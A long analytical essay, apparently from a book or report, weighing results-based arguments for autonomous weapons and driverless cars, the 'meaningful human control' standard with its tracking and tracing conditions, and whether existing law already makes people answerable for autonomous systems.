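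4. So the machine should decide, at that task and for as long as it does better.

This argument does not require the machine to understand what it does, and it favours people wherever the machine does worse. The comparison has to be between ways of doing the same job, because a robot can avoid killing civilians by never firing, and a car can avoid hitting anyone by never moving.

The reasoning is much less controversial for cars. Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons on the grounds that they disrespect their targets, but in 2017 he and Mark Howard argued that people should no longer be allowed to drive once driverless cars are safer than human drivers. These positions are consistent, because driverless cars are not meant to kill anyone. But the four steps do not depend on the machine's purpose, so anyone who accepts them for cars has to explain why they fail for weapons.

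### Arkin's argument from human failings

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known military version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, published in 2010. He thinks robots could behave better in battle than soldiers, who sometimes break the laws of war out of fear, anger, frustration or a wish for revenge. He does not expect the robots to behave perfectly.

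Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down. It may contain a bomb or a family that has not seen the sign. A soldier who waits to find out may die, so he has a strong reason to shoot early. A robot could let the car come closer, because the army would lose only a machine if the car exploded with nobody else nearby. It could therefore shoot later and with better information. Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy in his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*.

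Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person can. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which he thinks contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots need not have this tendency. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report the crimes it observed, and the soldiers might behave better if they knew this. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) describes one of his examples, in which a robot pilot does not fire on a tank beside a cemetery where civilians have gathered, but later attacks another tank in a more remote place.

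The point about fear is the most convincing of these. The cemetery example assumes that the robot can recognise the civilians, which is much of the difficulty. Lack of fear will not prevent mistakes by a network that has learned to associate tanks with muddy ground.

Human feeling also restrains soldiers. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of the American soldiers he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's evidence, but if he was even partly right, replacing soldiers with machines would remove a reluctance to fire that has spared many people. Atrocities also don't always begin with a soldier losing control. Arkin's own list of reasons for killing civilians includes punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage. He says such thinking is alien to artificial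 intelligence, but the leaders who would send the robots are capable of it, and human soldiers can refuse their orders.

Arkin expects robots to outperform soldiers, but "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations, working alongside soldiers in wars between states. His laboratory had built a prototype with an ethical governor, a software check on firing, but had tested it only in simulation. He supported Christof Heyns's call for a moratorium until the technology met international standards. But he thinks there might be a moral duty to use robots if they came to protect civilians better than soldiers do. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies attacking cities should use precision-guided munitions.

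### What American troops told the Army in 2006

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a survey that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Jerry Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. Arkin gives these figures, among others:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
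|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. About 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

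The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, replied that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports her reply, but also that 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants. Pollock's point may hold for torture, where the published figures concern opinions, but not for mistreatment.

The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger and heavy fighting are associated with misconduct. It is much weaker evidence that robots would save civilian lives, because it mostly measured property damage and hitting people, not unlawful killing. Robots would also not necessarily replace the soldiers who do these things. A robot guarding a road, for example, would not replace a soldier who kicks in a door during a house search.

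Ethics training may also be a cheaper remedy than robots. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq whose leaders held discussions of 60 to 90 minutes around clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of the soldiers surveyed said they had needlessly damaged property, compared with 5.0% of a separate sample three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers may have simply repeated the answers they had recently been taught. Even so, the results count against Arkin's view that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in battle, even when trained. Another finding supports his case for robots.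 The frequency and intensity of combat were the best predictors of misconduct, so using robots in the heaviest fighting would keep soldiers out of the conditions where misconduct is most likely.

### Defenders writing now

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Nathan Wood responds to the objection that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. He thinks critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, since an army can lawfully use a bomb even though a bomb cannot tell anyone apart. This removes that objection, but a lawful autonomous weapon might still kill more civilians than human soldiers would.

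Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, is closer to Arkin and argues that refusing to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm may itself be a moral failing. But he also insists that people remain accountable for every decision to use force, so he defends using AI more clearly than he defends letting it act independently.

The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* points out that fatigue, anger or prejudice has often led people to kill, and adds that a human operator must still activate each autonomous weapon. The second point weakens the first, since an angry or prejudiced operator can activate one.

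### Driverless cars and the cost of delay

The civil argument is that driverless cars could prevent road deaths. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that even a 5% reduction would save hundreds of them. They conclude that if driverless cars would achieve this, the state has a powerful reason to support the technology, for example by keeping manufacturers' liability for crashes from becoming so heavy that development stops.

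An illustrative sum shows how delay costs lives. Suppose that 40,000 people die on the roads each year, that a tenth of all travel moves to driverless cars, and that these cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile. The number of lives saved each year is

40,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 800.

If a regulator holds the cars back for a year, 800 people die who would otherwise have lived. Regulators are probably more cautious than the numbers justify because nobody can identify those people, while the name of a pedestrian killed by a driverless car becomes widely known.

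Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, built a model to compare early and late introduction of driverless cars over several decades. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the model's scenarios. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American travel after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which then spread faster but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined.

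RAND explains that the model relies on its users' assumptions about how fast the cars will spread and improve, and does not predict either. Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve faster when more of them were on the road, which is why waiting would lead to so many more deaths. Kalra did not recommend releasing cars that are barely better than average. A public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, so she thought the right time was probably somewhere between the two scenarios. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the study.

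### Which assumptions carry the 800

The sum looks simple because it leaves out who would otherwise have driven and how much people travel. Let *D* be the yearly deaths, *s* the share of travel that moves to driverless cars, and *r* the reduction in deaths per mile compared with the average driver. Let *k* be the death rate of the drivers replaced, as a multiple of the average, and *g* the extra travel that the cars encourage, as a fraction of the travel that moved. Then

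lives saved = *D* × *s* × [*k* − (1 + *g*) × (1 − *r*)].

With average drivers (*k* = 1) and no extra travel (*g* = 0), this again gives 800 lives saved a year. But the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. If the cars mostly replace careful drivers with half the average death rate, *k* is 0.5 and there are 1,200 more deaths a year. If they mostly carry people who would otherwise have driven drunk, at twice the average rate, they save 4,800 lives a year. Over this range, which drivers the cars replace affects the result more than the cars' 20% safety advantage over the average driver.

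Extra travel can also cancel the safety gain. With average drivers, 25% more travel in cars that are 20% safer per mile leaves the number of deaths unchanged. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin mention extra travel only as a possible environmental harm, but it also affects the safety argument.

A delay may also save lives. If a year of further testing raised the reduction in deaths from 20% to 22%, the cars would save 80 more lives a year, and after ten years this would make up for the 800 lost during the delay. There would be no such gain if the cars improved just as much on the road, as Kalra and Groves expected.

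The share of travel is the easiest assumption to check. At the rate Waymo reported in February 2026, its cars drive about 200 million miles a year, out of more than three trillion that Americans drive. With that share and the same 20%, the calculation gives about one life saved every two years. The argument from delay is therefore mostly about the lives a much larger fleet would save later. Crash records are needed to check whether any car achieves the 20%.

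### A person with the same equipment

Much of Arkin's case supports better equipment rather than autonomy, because he compares a robot with a soldier who lacks the robot's advantages. An army could let the soldier control the robot from a safe place. The soldier would not need to shoot early to save his own life, sensors could show him what was behind a wall, and a camera could record crimes without controlling a gun.

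Arkin answers in part that people also misuse drones they control from a distance. He cites reports that faulted drone operators over civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and he worries that killing from far away comes to seem unreal. Keeping operators out of danger therefore does not prevent every human failing, and remote control also needs a radio link that the enemy may jam.

For cars, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suppose that automation reduces accidents by 15% and that an attentive passenger, ready to take over, would lower the death rate by another 15%. They think the passenger would then have a duty to pay attention, but they doubt that people could do it. German cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres, and hardly anyone could stay attentive for that long in an even safer car. A nervous passenger might also override the car when it was about to respond correctly.

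Someone who judges by results can accept this objection without giving up the general view. They can compare three options, a person alone, a machine alone, and a person working with a machine, and hold that whichever does best should decide.

### Easier wars

Peter Asaro and Heather Roff have both objected that governments may go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of their citizens. As with extra travel, more wars could cancel out the gain in safety. If robots kill 20% fewer civilians in each war but there are 25% more wars of the same size, the total number of civilian deaths stays the same. Arkin acknowledges the problem in his 2013 essay but leaves his answer to his other writings.

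Defenders can reply that body armour and cruise missiles also make war less dangerous for the side that has them, and few people would leave soldiers unprotected to keep their government cautious. Some wars are also worth fighting. The loss of 18 American soldiers in a battle in Somalia in 1993 made the United States much less willing to intervene during the genocide in Rwanda the next year. Defenders can also argue that governments must have a just cause and try peaceful means first, whatever weapons they own, so the government, not the robot, is to blame for a needless war.

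Anyone who judges by results can't really make that last reply. If robots lead to more wars, the deaths count against using them, even if a president deserves all the blame. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this effect, and it could easily outweigh a modest improvement in how robots fight.

### Who bears the new risks

If driverless cars halved the 32,000 yearly road deaths, that could mean saving 20,000 people while killing 4,000 others who would have lived, as the philosopher Patrick Lin points out in a passage quoted by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. He finds this trade troubling because the 4,000 may never have agreed to it.

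Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that a liberal state may not sacrifice some people's right to life for the benefit of others. But they argue that the state should judge a policy by the risks each person faces when it is adopted, not by who turns out to be unlucky. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than going by boat, telling a friend to fly is good advice even if the plane crashes. A glued-in windscreen occasionally delays a rescue and someone dies as a result, but having the windscreen was still in that person's interest.

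This is a good reply, but it works only if no identifiable group faces a higher risk, as they acknowledge. A lower average risk can hide an increase for one group. Suppose that 80 passengers and 20 pedestrians die each year in a city, and that driverless cars change this to 55 passengers and 25 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 20%, but the risk to pedestrians rises by a quarter. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, so their lack of consent is not enough to condemn the new cars. But they can reasonably object if making passengers safer puts pedestrians in more danger. Regulators could address this objection by requiring that the cars leave no group worse off, which is stricter than requiring a lower average risk.

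Robots could also shift risk in war. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that a state must spare its own soldiers unnecessary lethal, moral and psychological risk, and so must deploy sophisticated autonomous weapons. But protecting soldiers does not necessarily protect civilians. Arkin's robot protects civilians only if its commander is willing to lose it while it waits to be sure of its target. An army short of robots may set them to fire early, and civilians would then bear the risk that soldiers no longer take.

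### Losing the habit of judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people acquire moral skills through practice and may lose them if machines take over the practice. An officer who has never had to decide whether to fire near a crowd may be a poor judge of when to send a robot that will decide for her. The loss would matter most in unfamiliar situations, where a trained system is least reliable and someone may need to overrule it.

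Armies could try to preserve the skill through training, as airlines do by having pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. The ethics training that Warner and colleagues studied gives some reason for hope, since soldiers seem to have learned from discussing film clips. But those soldiers were trained during a hard deployment, and their leaders were encouraged to connect each clip to problems the unit was facing. Soldiers who had only ever watched robots fight might learn much less from the same films.

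Driving involves less moral judgement, and if people forgot how to do it, the loss would be mostly practical. The loss would become dangerous if car makers still expected passengers to take over in an emergency.

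## The case for autonomy under meaningful human control

Some writers think a machine may act on its own in the moment, provided that people have set its limits and understand what it might do within them. They call this meaningful human control. They reject both the demand that a person make every decision to kill and the rule that the decision should go to whichever performs better, the person or the machine. Under their standard, a warship's guns could shoot down missiles faster than a sailor could react, but an army could not release a weapon over a whole province without knowing what it would hit.

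### From a campaign phrase to two conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to the British government. A minister had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 military doctrine paper had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire using only its own sensors as a small technical step, which would be legal if the software properly assessed the law's requirements. Article 36 objected that the promise excluded very little, because somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. It asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The operator would need enough information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, and the weapon's effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action,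 and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

The words "individual attacks" matter because the law of war places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomy would widen what counts as one attack. If a month's search of a whole region counts as one attack, a commander can judge it lawful overall even if some of its strikes would be unlawful on their own. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without "individual attacks". This left it unclear whether humans had to control the weapon, its targeting functions or each attack.

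Two philosophers at Delft gave the phrase a more exact meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, began with a theory of moral responsibility by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for what they do if the process that led to the action responds to reasons and is also their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has undergone brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people act, and arrive at two conditions, both of them necessary:

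- **Tracking.** The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how its use may affect the world, and (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

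Tracking depends on how a system would behave if circumstances were different. A program that labels photographs of wolves correctly because they all have snow in the background is not tracking wolves, since it would also label a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that has hit only lawful targets so far is not tracking its commander's reasons if it would still have fired when those reasons changed.

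Under tracing, a person can be responsible for harm because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person to a chain of people who build and use a machine.

### The radar and the bus

A loitering munition is a small expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a brochure from the Israeli manufacturer, advertises a model that hunts enemy radars as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". INSS's *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, an overview from an Israeli research institute, also says that seekers that find a radar by its emissions work without human involvement.

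Suppose a commander checks that a country road is empty, then launches a munition of this kind to destroy an air-defence radar beside it. Twenty minutes later, a civilian bus stops next to the radar, and the munition dives to attack the radar.

Tracking fails here. The bus gives the commander a strong reason to call off the attack, because destroying one radar may kill thirty passengers. But the bus does not change the radar's signal, so the munition attacks just as it would if the road were empty.

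Tracing may still hold. If the commander knew that the seeker could not detect a bus and that she would have to answer for whatever the munition hit, one person meets both parts of the condition. Tracing fails if the manufacturer's engineers knew about the limitation but assumed that the army would deal with it, while the commander accepted responsibility but believed the software would spare civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case like this, in which different people have the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

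One way to restore tracking is to put a camera on the munition and give the commander a radio link to it. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that IAI says operators of its Mini Harpy can stop an attack at any stage. An operator who sees the bus can then act on a reason to stop that the seeker misses, unless the enemy jams the link.

The commander can also change the circumstances. She might have troops close the road, have another drone watch it until the last moment, and launch from nearby so the flight takes two minutes. The munition still cannot detect a bus, but a bus is very unlikely to be there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of solution, suggesting that a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if it has its own lane.

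It is debatable whether this counts as tracking, because the munition would still hit a bus that got through. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system respond to the relevant reasons on a sufficient number of occasions, and the middle view needs this more lenient reading. On the strict reading, almost any weapon with a simple sensor would fail the tracking test, including those that defend ships in empty seas. But on the lenient reading, whether the munition passes depends on how sure the commander can be that the road will stay empty.

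### Longer searches, larger areas and looser targets

The commander becomes less sure as time passes. Suppose there is a civilian vehicle beside such a radar 5% of the time. If she has just seen that the road is empty, the chance of finding one there a minute later is close to zero. After several hours, her observation is almost useless, and the chance is back to about 5%. Article 36 adds that her intentions may change after the launch, for instance because her superiors have agreed to a ceasefire. In both cases tracking fails first. Tracing can still hold, because she may have known that she was launching on old information and be answerable for that.

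A larger area gives her more places to check. She may know one stretch of road well but not the surroundings of twenty radars spread over a district, one of which may be next to a school. Tracking fails because the munition attacks every radar alike, even though the reasons for and against attacking differ from place to place. Tracing also weakens because she can no longer foresee what her decision may do. However, Article 36 points out that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land, and claims only that a larger area means less control where the surroundings are equally complex.

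Widening the target type is probably the most damaging change. If the munition attacks anything that looks like a military vehicle, the bus itself might become the target. The commander may also be unable to say what the software classifies as a military vehicle, especially if a trained network makes the comparison. Wood and Rebera argue that users of such opaque systems may not know which limits to impose, because they do not know what mistakes are possible. If the engineers do not know either, nobody meets the first part of the tracing condition, even if the commander is willing to take the blame.

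### A taxi with a remote helper

A driverless taxi has no commander, so it is less obvious whose reasons it should track. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla drivers, sorts the relevant reasons by level: moral (such as respecting traffic regulations), strategic (such as going home), tactical (such as overtaking) and operational (such as steering). A taxi passenger supplies the destination but not much else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a driverless car should follow all the traffic rules set by the public authority and some unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them.

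These reasons can conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which is about software agents, points out that a system can respond perfectly to the person nearest to it and fail people further away. A self-driving taxi that broke the speed limit because its passenger was late, for example, would fail other road users.

When a child runs into the road, the taxi tracks the right reason if it brakes. The remote helper is too slow to matter there, but can help when, say, a police officer signals the car to turn back and the software cannot interpret the gesture. If the car stops and requests help, the helper can supply the missing reason. But Waymo's remote staff wait for requests, so this works only when the car detects a problem. The car will not send a request if its software misclassifies the officer as an ordinary pedestrian.

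The passenger cannot satisfy the tracing condition, because he usually knows very little about the system. The helper is also a poor candidate, because she sees only a few moments of a journey and may not know what triggered the request for advice or whether the car will follow it. A better candidate is the manager who approves the service for a particular city, if he or she understands the test results and accepts responsibility for what follows. Otherwise there may be a gap like the one in the radar case, with engineers relying on the helpers to catch what the car misses and the helpers assuming that the car can operate safely without them.

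Expanding the area of operation raises much the same problem for autonomous taxis as for weapons. When a company that has run its cars on dry suburban streets extends the service to snowy ones, the manager's test results become a poorer guide because the conditions have changed. However, a taxi that can't interpret its surroundings can stop at the roadside and wait, while a munition can't wait indefinitely, although some designs can abandon the attack.

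### Turning the conditions into orders and equipment

*Limits on autonomy in weapon systems* (2020), produced by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) with the Red Cross, describes practical measures for keeping autonomous weapons under human control. These measures restrict the weapon, control the surroundings or give people a way to intervene, and most attacks would need some of each.

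In the radar attack, the weapon might be restricted to a five-kilometre square, a fifteen-minute search and the signal of one type of military radar. Its software can also list places it must never strike, such as hospitals. If the weapon leaves the square, runs out of time or malfunctions, a fail-safe makes it return, shut down or destroy itself where this will do no harm. These limits still work when the enemy jams the radio, which is a large advantage over supervision. But an object's legal protection can change while its technical signature stays the same, so SIPRI does not consider a narrow target profile enough by itself.

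Control of the surroundings means keeping civilians away. Navies can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships by radio. On land, armies have put fences and signs around minefields, but SIPRI reports that these did not protect civilians well enough, which is a bad precedent for any plan that relies on closing a road.

An off switch needs a working link, a picture of the target area and enough time to use it. SIPRI notes that delays between an operator's decision and the weapon's response range from milliseconds to minutes. The operator also needs to have looked properly. SIPRI suggests that a system that proposes targets for approval may in effect be autonomous if the person merely rubber-stamps its proposals. How well people supervise machines is a large question in itself, but the number of people needed is already a difficulty. SIPRI cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for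 the safe number of humans:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1,

where *N*ᵥ is the number of vehicles, *N*ₚ the number of payloads on them, and the extra person is a safety officer. Two munitions with one payload each would need five people. An army that wanted autonomy in order to save manpower would not welcome this.

Much of the work comes before any attack. Engineers have to test the weapon in a range of conditions, including realistic ones such as clutter, decoys and jamming, or the commander cannot know what the limits she sets will achieve. SIPRI also recommends trials with the intended users, because the designers may have expected more of operators than they can do. Training should cover what the weapon cannot do, when to distrust it and how to handle unusual cases, and it has to continue or the skills will fade. These preparations help with tracing as well as safety, because a commander who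 has watched the munition dive at a radar and fail to detect a parked bus is much better placed to understand what she is launching.

### Attempts to measure control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require tracking to be demonstrable but do not provide a test. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that nobody had yet specified the general properties that would put their conditions into practice in different settings. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also calls for verifiable results, and adds that tracking requires a system to recognise its situation reliably. On that account, testing for human control includes testing how reliably the machine perceives its situation.

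*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives the most explicit measure of human control. It concerns software weapons, but the method could apply to robots. The state that deploys a weapon is scored on five dimensions: how well it understands the weapon, how well it can predict the weapon's actions, how well it can override the weapon in real time, how much time it has to intervene, and how well it can audit the weapon's decisions afterwards. A weighted sum of the five scores gives the overall level of control. The paper acknowledges that there is no published basis for weighting this set of dimensions.

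Adding the scores together is risky because high scores on some dimensions can offset a serious weakness on another. With equal weights, a munition that scores 100% on four dimensions and zero on override gets 80%, while one that scores 70% on all five gets only 70%. If the bus stops beside the radar, nobody can call off the first munition, and a perfect audit afterwards will not help the passengers. The proposed pass mark is the lowest score of any system that meets the legal requirements of distinction and proportionality. A weapon below the mark must therefore fail at least one of them, but a weapon above it does not necessarily meet both. Requiring a minimum score on each dimension would be safer.

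For cars, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of behaviour in partly automated driving with drivers' own reports. The experiment tests how far different ways of sharing the driving task let drivers experience meaningful control, and how the measurements relate to that experience. The comparison is useful because a driver may feel in control of a car that would not respond when it mattered. But it covers only the driver's side of control. A pedestrian also has reasons that the car should respond to, and a questionnaire given to the driver cannot show whether it does.

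### Vagueness, distance and speed

A common complaint is that "meaningful human control" is too vague to enforce. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who support the idea, credit it with a "constructive ambiguity" that helps states talk, but accept that its content still has to be defined. Article 36 replies that any other adjective would be equally vague until states agreed on the elements of control, and that "meaningful" marks the need for a threshold. This is a reasonable defence of the phrase as a way to start negotiations, but a commander could not use it to judge whether three hours is too long. The law already depends on vague words, including "excessive" in the rule of proportionality, and a treaty could set specific limits for particular kinds of weapon. Investigators could then check the munition's settings against those limits.

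The two conditions are more exact, but they leave room for moral disagreement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that someone must first decide whose reasons are relevant. They also hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, because it does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses the opposite view, that a system must respond to good reasons and not just to its user's motives. The first view seems more useful because it separates who controlled the weapon from whether the attack was right. It also means that meaningful control is never enough to make an attack acceptable.

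Others worry that the conditions are too easy to meet, because the relevant reasons may be those of designers or lawmakers far from the scene. Asaro holds that someone must make a decision close in time to each attack. Mark Roorda disagrees and thinks commanders keep sufficient control if they follow existing NATO targeting procedures before deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance, but they doubt that the procedures are enough. A commander may have to weigh many things, including the weapon's accuracy, the chance that an enemy has tampered with its software, and the training of its operators, and she may not understand them all even if she has an official duty to.

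SIPRI argues more strictly that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. This is right for the munition, because no engineer could have foreseen the conditions on that road that afternoon. It is less convincing for the taxi, because the reason to brake for a child is the same on every street and a designer can build in that response years ahead. Control exercised in advance is therefore adequate where the relevant reasons hardly vary, but in war they vary a great deal.

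Critics on the other side object that human control is too slow. If a person must approve each shot, a ship facing a large number of incoming missiles may sink. Meaningful control can take other forms, however, and SIPRI accepts that tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings can compensate when people cannot react in time. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders write directives in advance to govern what an autonomous system may do. A later work with the same title (2026) proposes replacing the word "control" with "command", partly because supervision may limit the abilities that make autonomy worth having.

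Directives written in advance are sensible for missile defence. They help less with the bus, because someone must have anticipated it and the munition must be able to detect it. Speed also matters less in that case, because a munition that has been circling for an hour can usually wait another thirty seconds while someone looks at the road, if the link is working.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

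The US defence department's 2012 directive, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), instead requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Much of the argument about this wording concerns the adjective. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it is general, whereas what counts as "appropriate" depends on the context. An official could decide that very little judgement is appropriate when a weapon has to act quickly. But Article 36 also says that the choice of adjective should not delay the work of defining control. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* treats the choice as fairly unimportant and focuses instead on whether a person has enough information to decide if an action is lawful.

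The difference between judgement and control is more important. The commander in the radar case exercised judgement when she looked at the empty road and decided to launch. Twenty minutes later she had no control, because she could not have acted on a new judgement even if someone had telephoned her about the bus. Her decision to launch might satisfy the American wording, if officials considered that level of judgement appropriate. That wording requires only a design that allows people to exercise judgement, and it does not mention individual attacks. Article 36's version is stricter because it requires a capacity for timely intervention where a weapon operates for long enough to need it.

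Diplomats have tried to combine the two. According to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, draft rules under discussion at the United Nations refer to "appropriate human judgement and control". States' existing weapons will influence how they interpret whatever wording they adopt. Bode and Watts (2023) argue in *Loitering munitions* that these munitions already set problematic precedents for human control. A state that has used a radar-hunting munition for years is unlikely to agree that its officers lacked meaningful control or appropriate judgement.

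## The case that existing law already makes people answerable

Several governments see no need for a new legal standard of human control because they think the law already makes people answerable for what autonomous robots do. They regard an autonomous weapon as still a weapon, just as a driverless car is still a product. If a kettle catches fire, a court looks at the company that made it, and lawyers who take this view would treat a robot the same way. A machine has no legal duties, so the duties stay with the people who design, sell or launch it.

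This claim is about law, and it could be true even if, as some philosophers argue, nobody deserves moral blame for what a learning machine does. A court can order a company to pay for a broken leg without deciding that anyone there behaved badly.

### What Russia, Turkey and the United States claim

In September 2026 Russia told a preparatory meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that existing law applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence. The Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for further limits or bans, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He said that human control helps ensure that armies obey the law, but that each state should decide what form the control takes.

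Turkey had taken a similar position on 4 September, when a group of government experts was finishing its report on autonomous weapons. A United Nations transcript shows that Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal duties. Turkey took the word "must" in the text to refer only to what each state was already obliged to do. It also said that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

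The newest American statement is a working paper of 4 November, quoted in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. In it, the United States argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or in need of new prohibitions, and that autonomous functions can help armies follow existing rules. It had already called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) added that what the law requires often depends on how an army uses a weapon. This is sensible, since the same munition may be lawful over an empty sea and unlawful over a town.

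However, these governments do not all mean the same thing by "existing law". The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia but not Turkey, Israel or the United States. Some of its rules bind other states as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as obligatory. But Turkey said that joining the consensus did not mean it accepted the report's wording as settled customary law. Existing law may therefore require less of Turkey, whose drones featured in the Libyan case, than of Russia.

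Both sides in the treaty talks agree that people cannot pass their responsibility to a machine. A draft of the report from the talks said so, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed that point. The Dutch chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint that some states still see gaps in accountability, because the law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. Russia and the United States conclude from the same fact that there is no gap.

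Even the defenders of this view accept that the details are unfinished. At the September meeting, the United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when an army should review a modified system again. France listed how to implement accountability in practice among the matters still missing from the report. A rule can bind people before all its details are settled, so these gaps don't refute the view, but they make it harder to claim that an officer can simply look up what to do.

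### One strike under the law of war

Suppose the munition in the commander's attack on the radar kills the thirty passengers of the bus. The first relevant duty arises years before the launch. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review new weapons. A state must determine whether the law would forbid using the weapon in some or all circumstances. Its reviewers would ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the munition at a particular military target and limit its effects.

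A state that fails to carry out the review breaks this duty, whatever its intentions. But the state does not have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. If a weapon uses a trained network, it is also unclear when the state has met the duty, because engineers may retrain the software after the review and change what the weapon attacks.

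The commander has respected the principle of distinction, because the radar is a military target. The law also forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, which might rule out a munition that dives at anything warm. Neither rule requires proof that she wanted civilians to die. A prosecutor would have to prove that only if he accused her of the war crime of attacking civilians.

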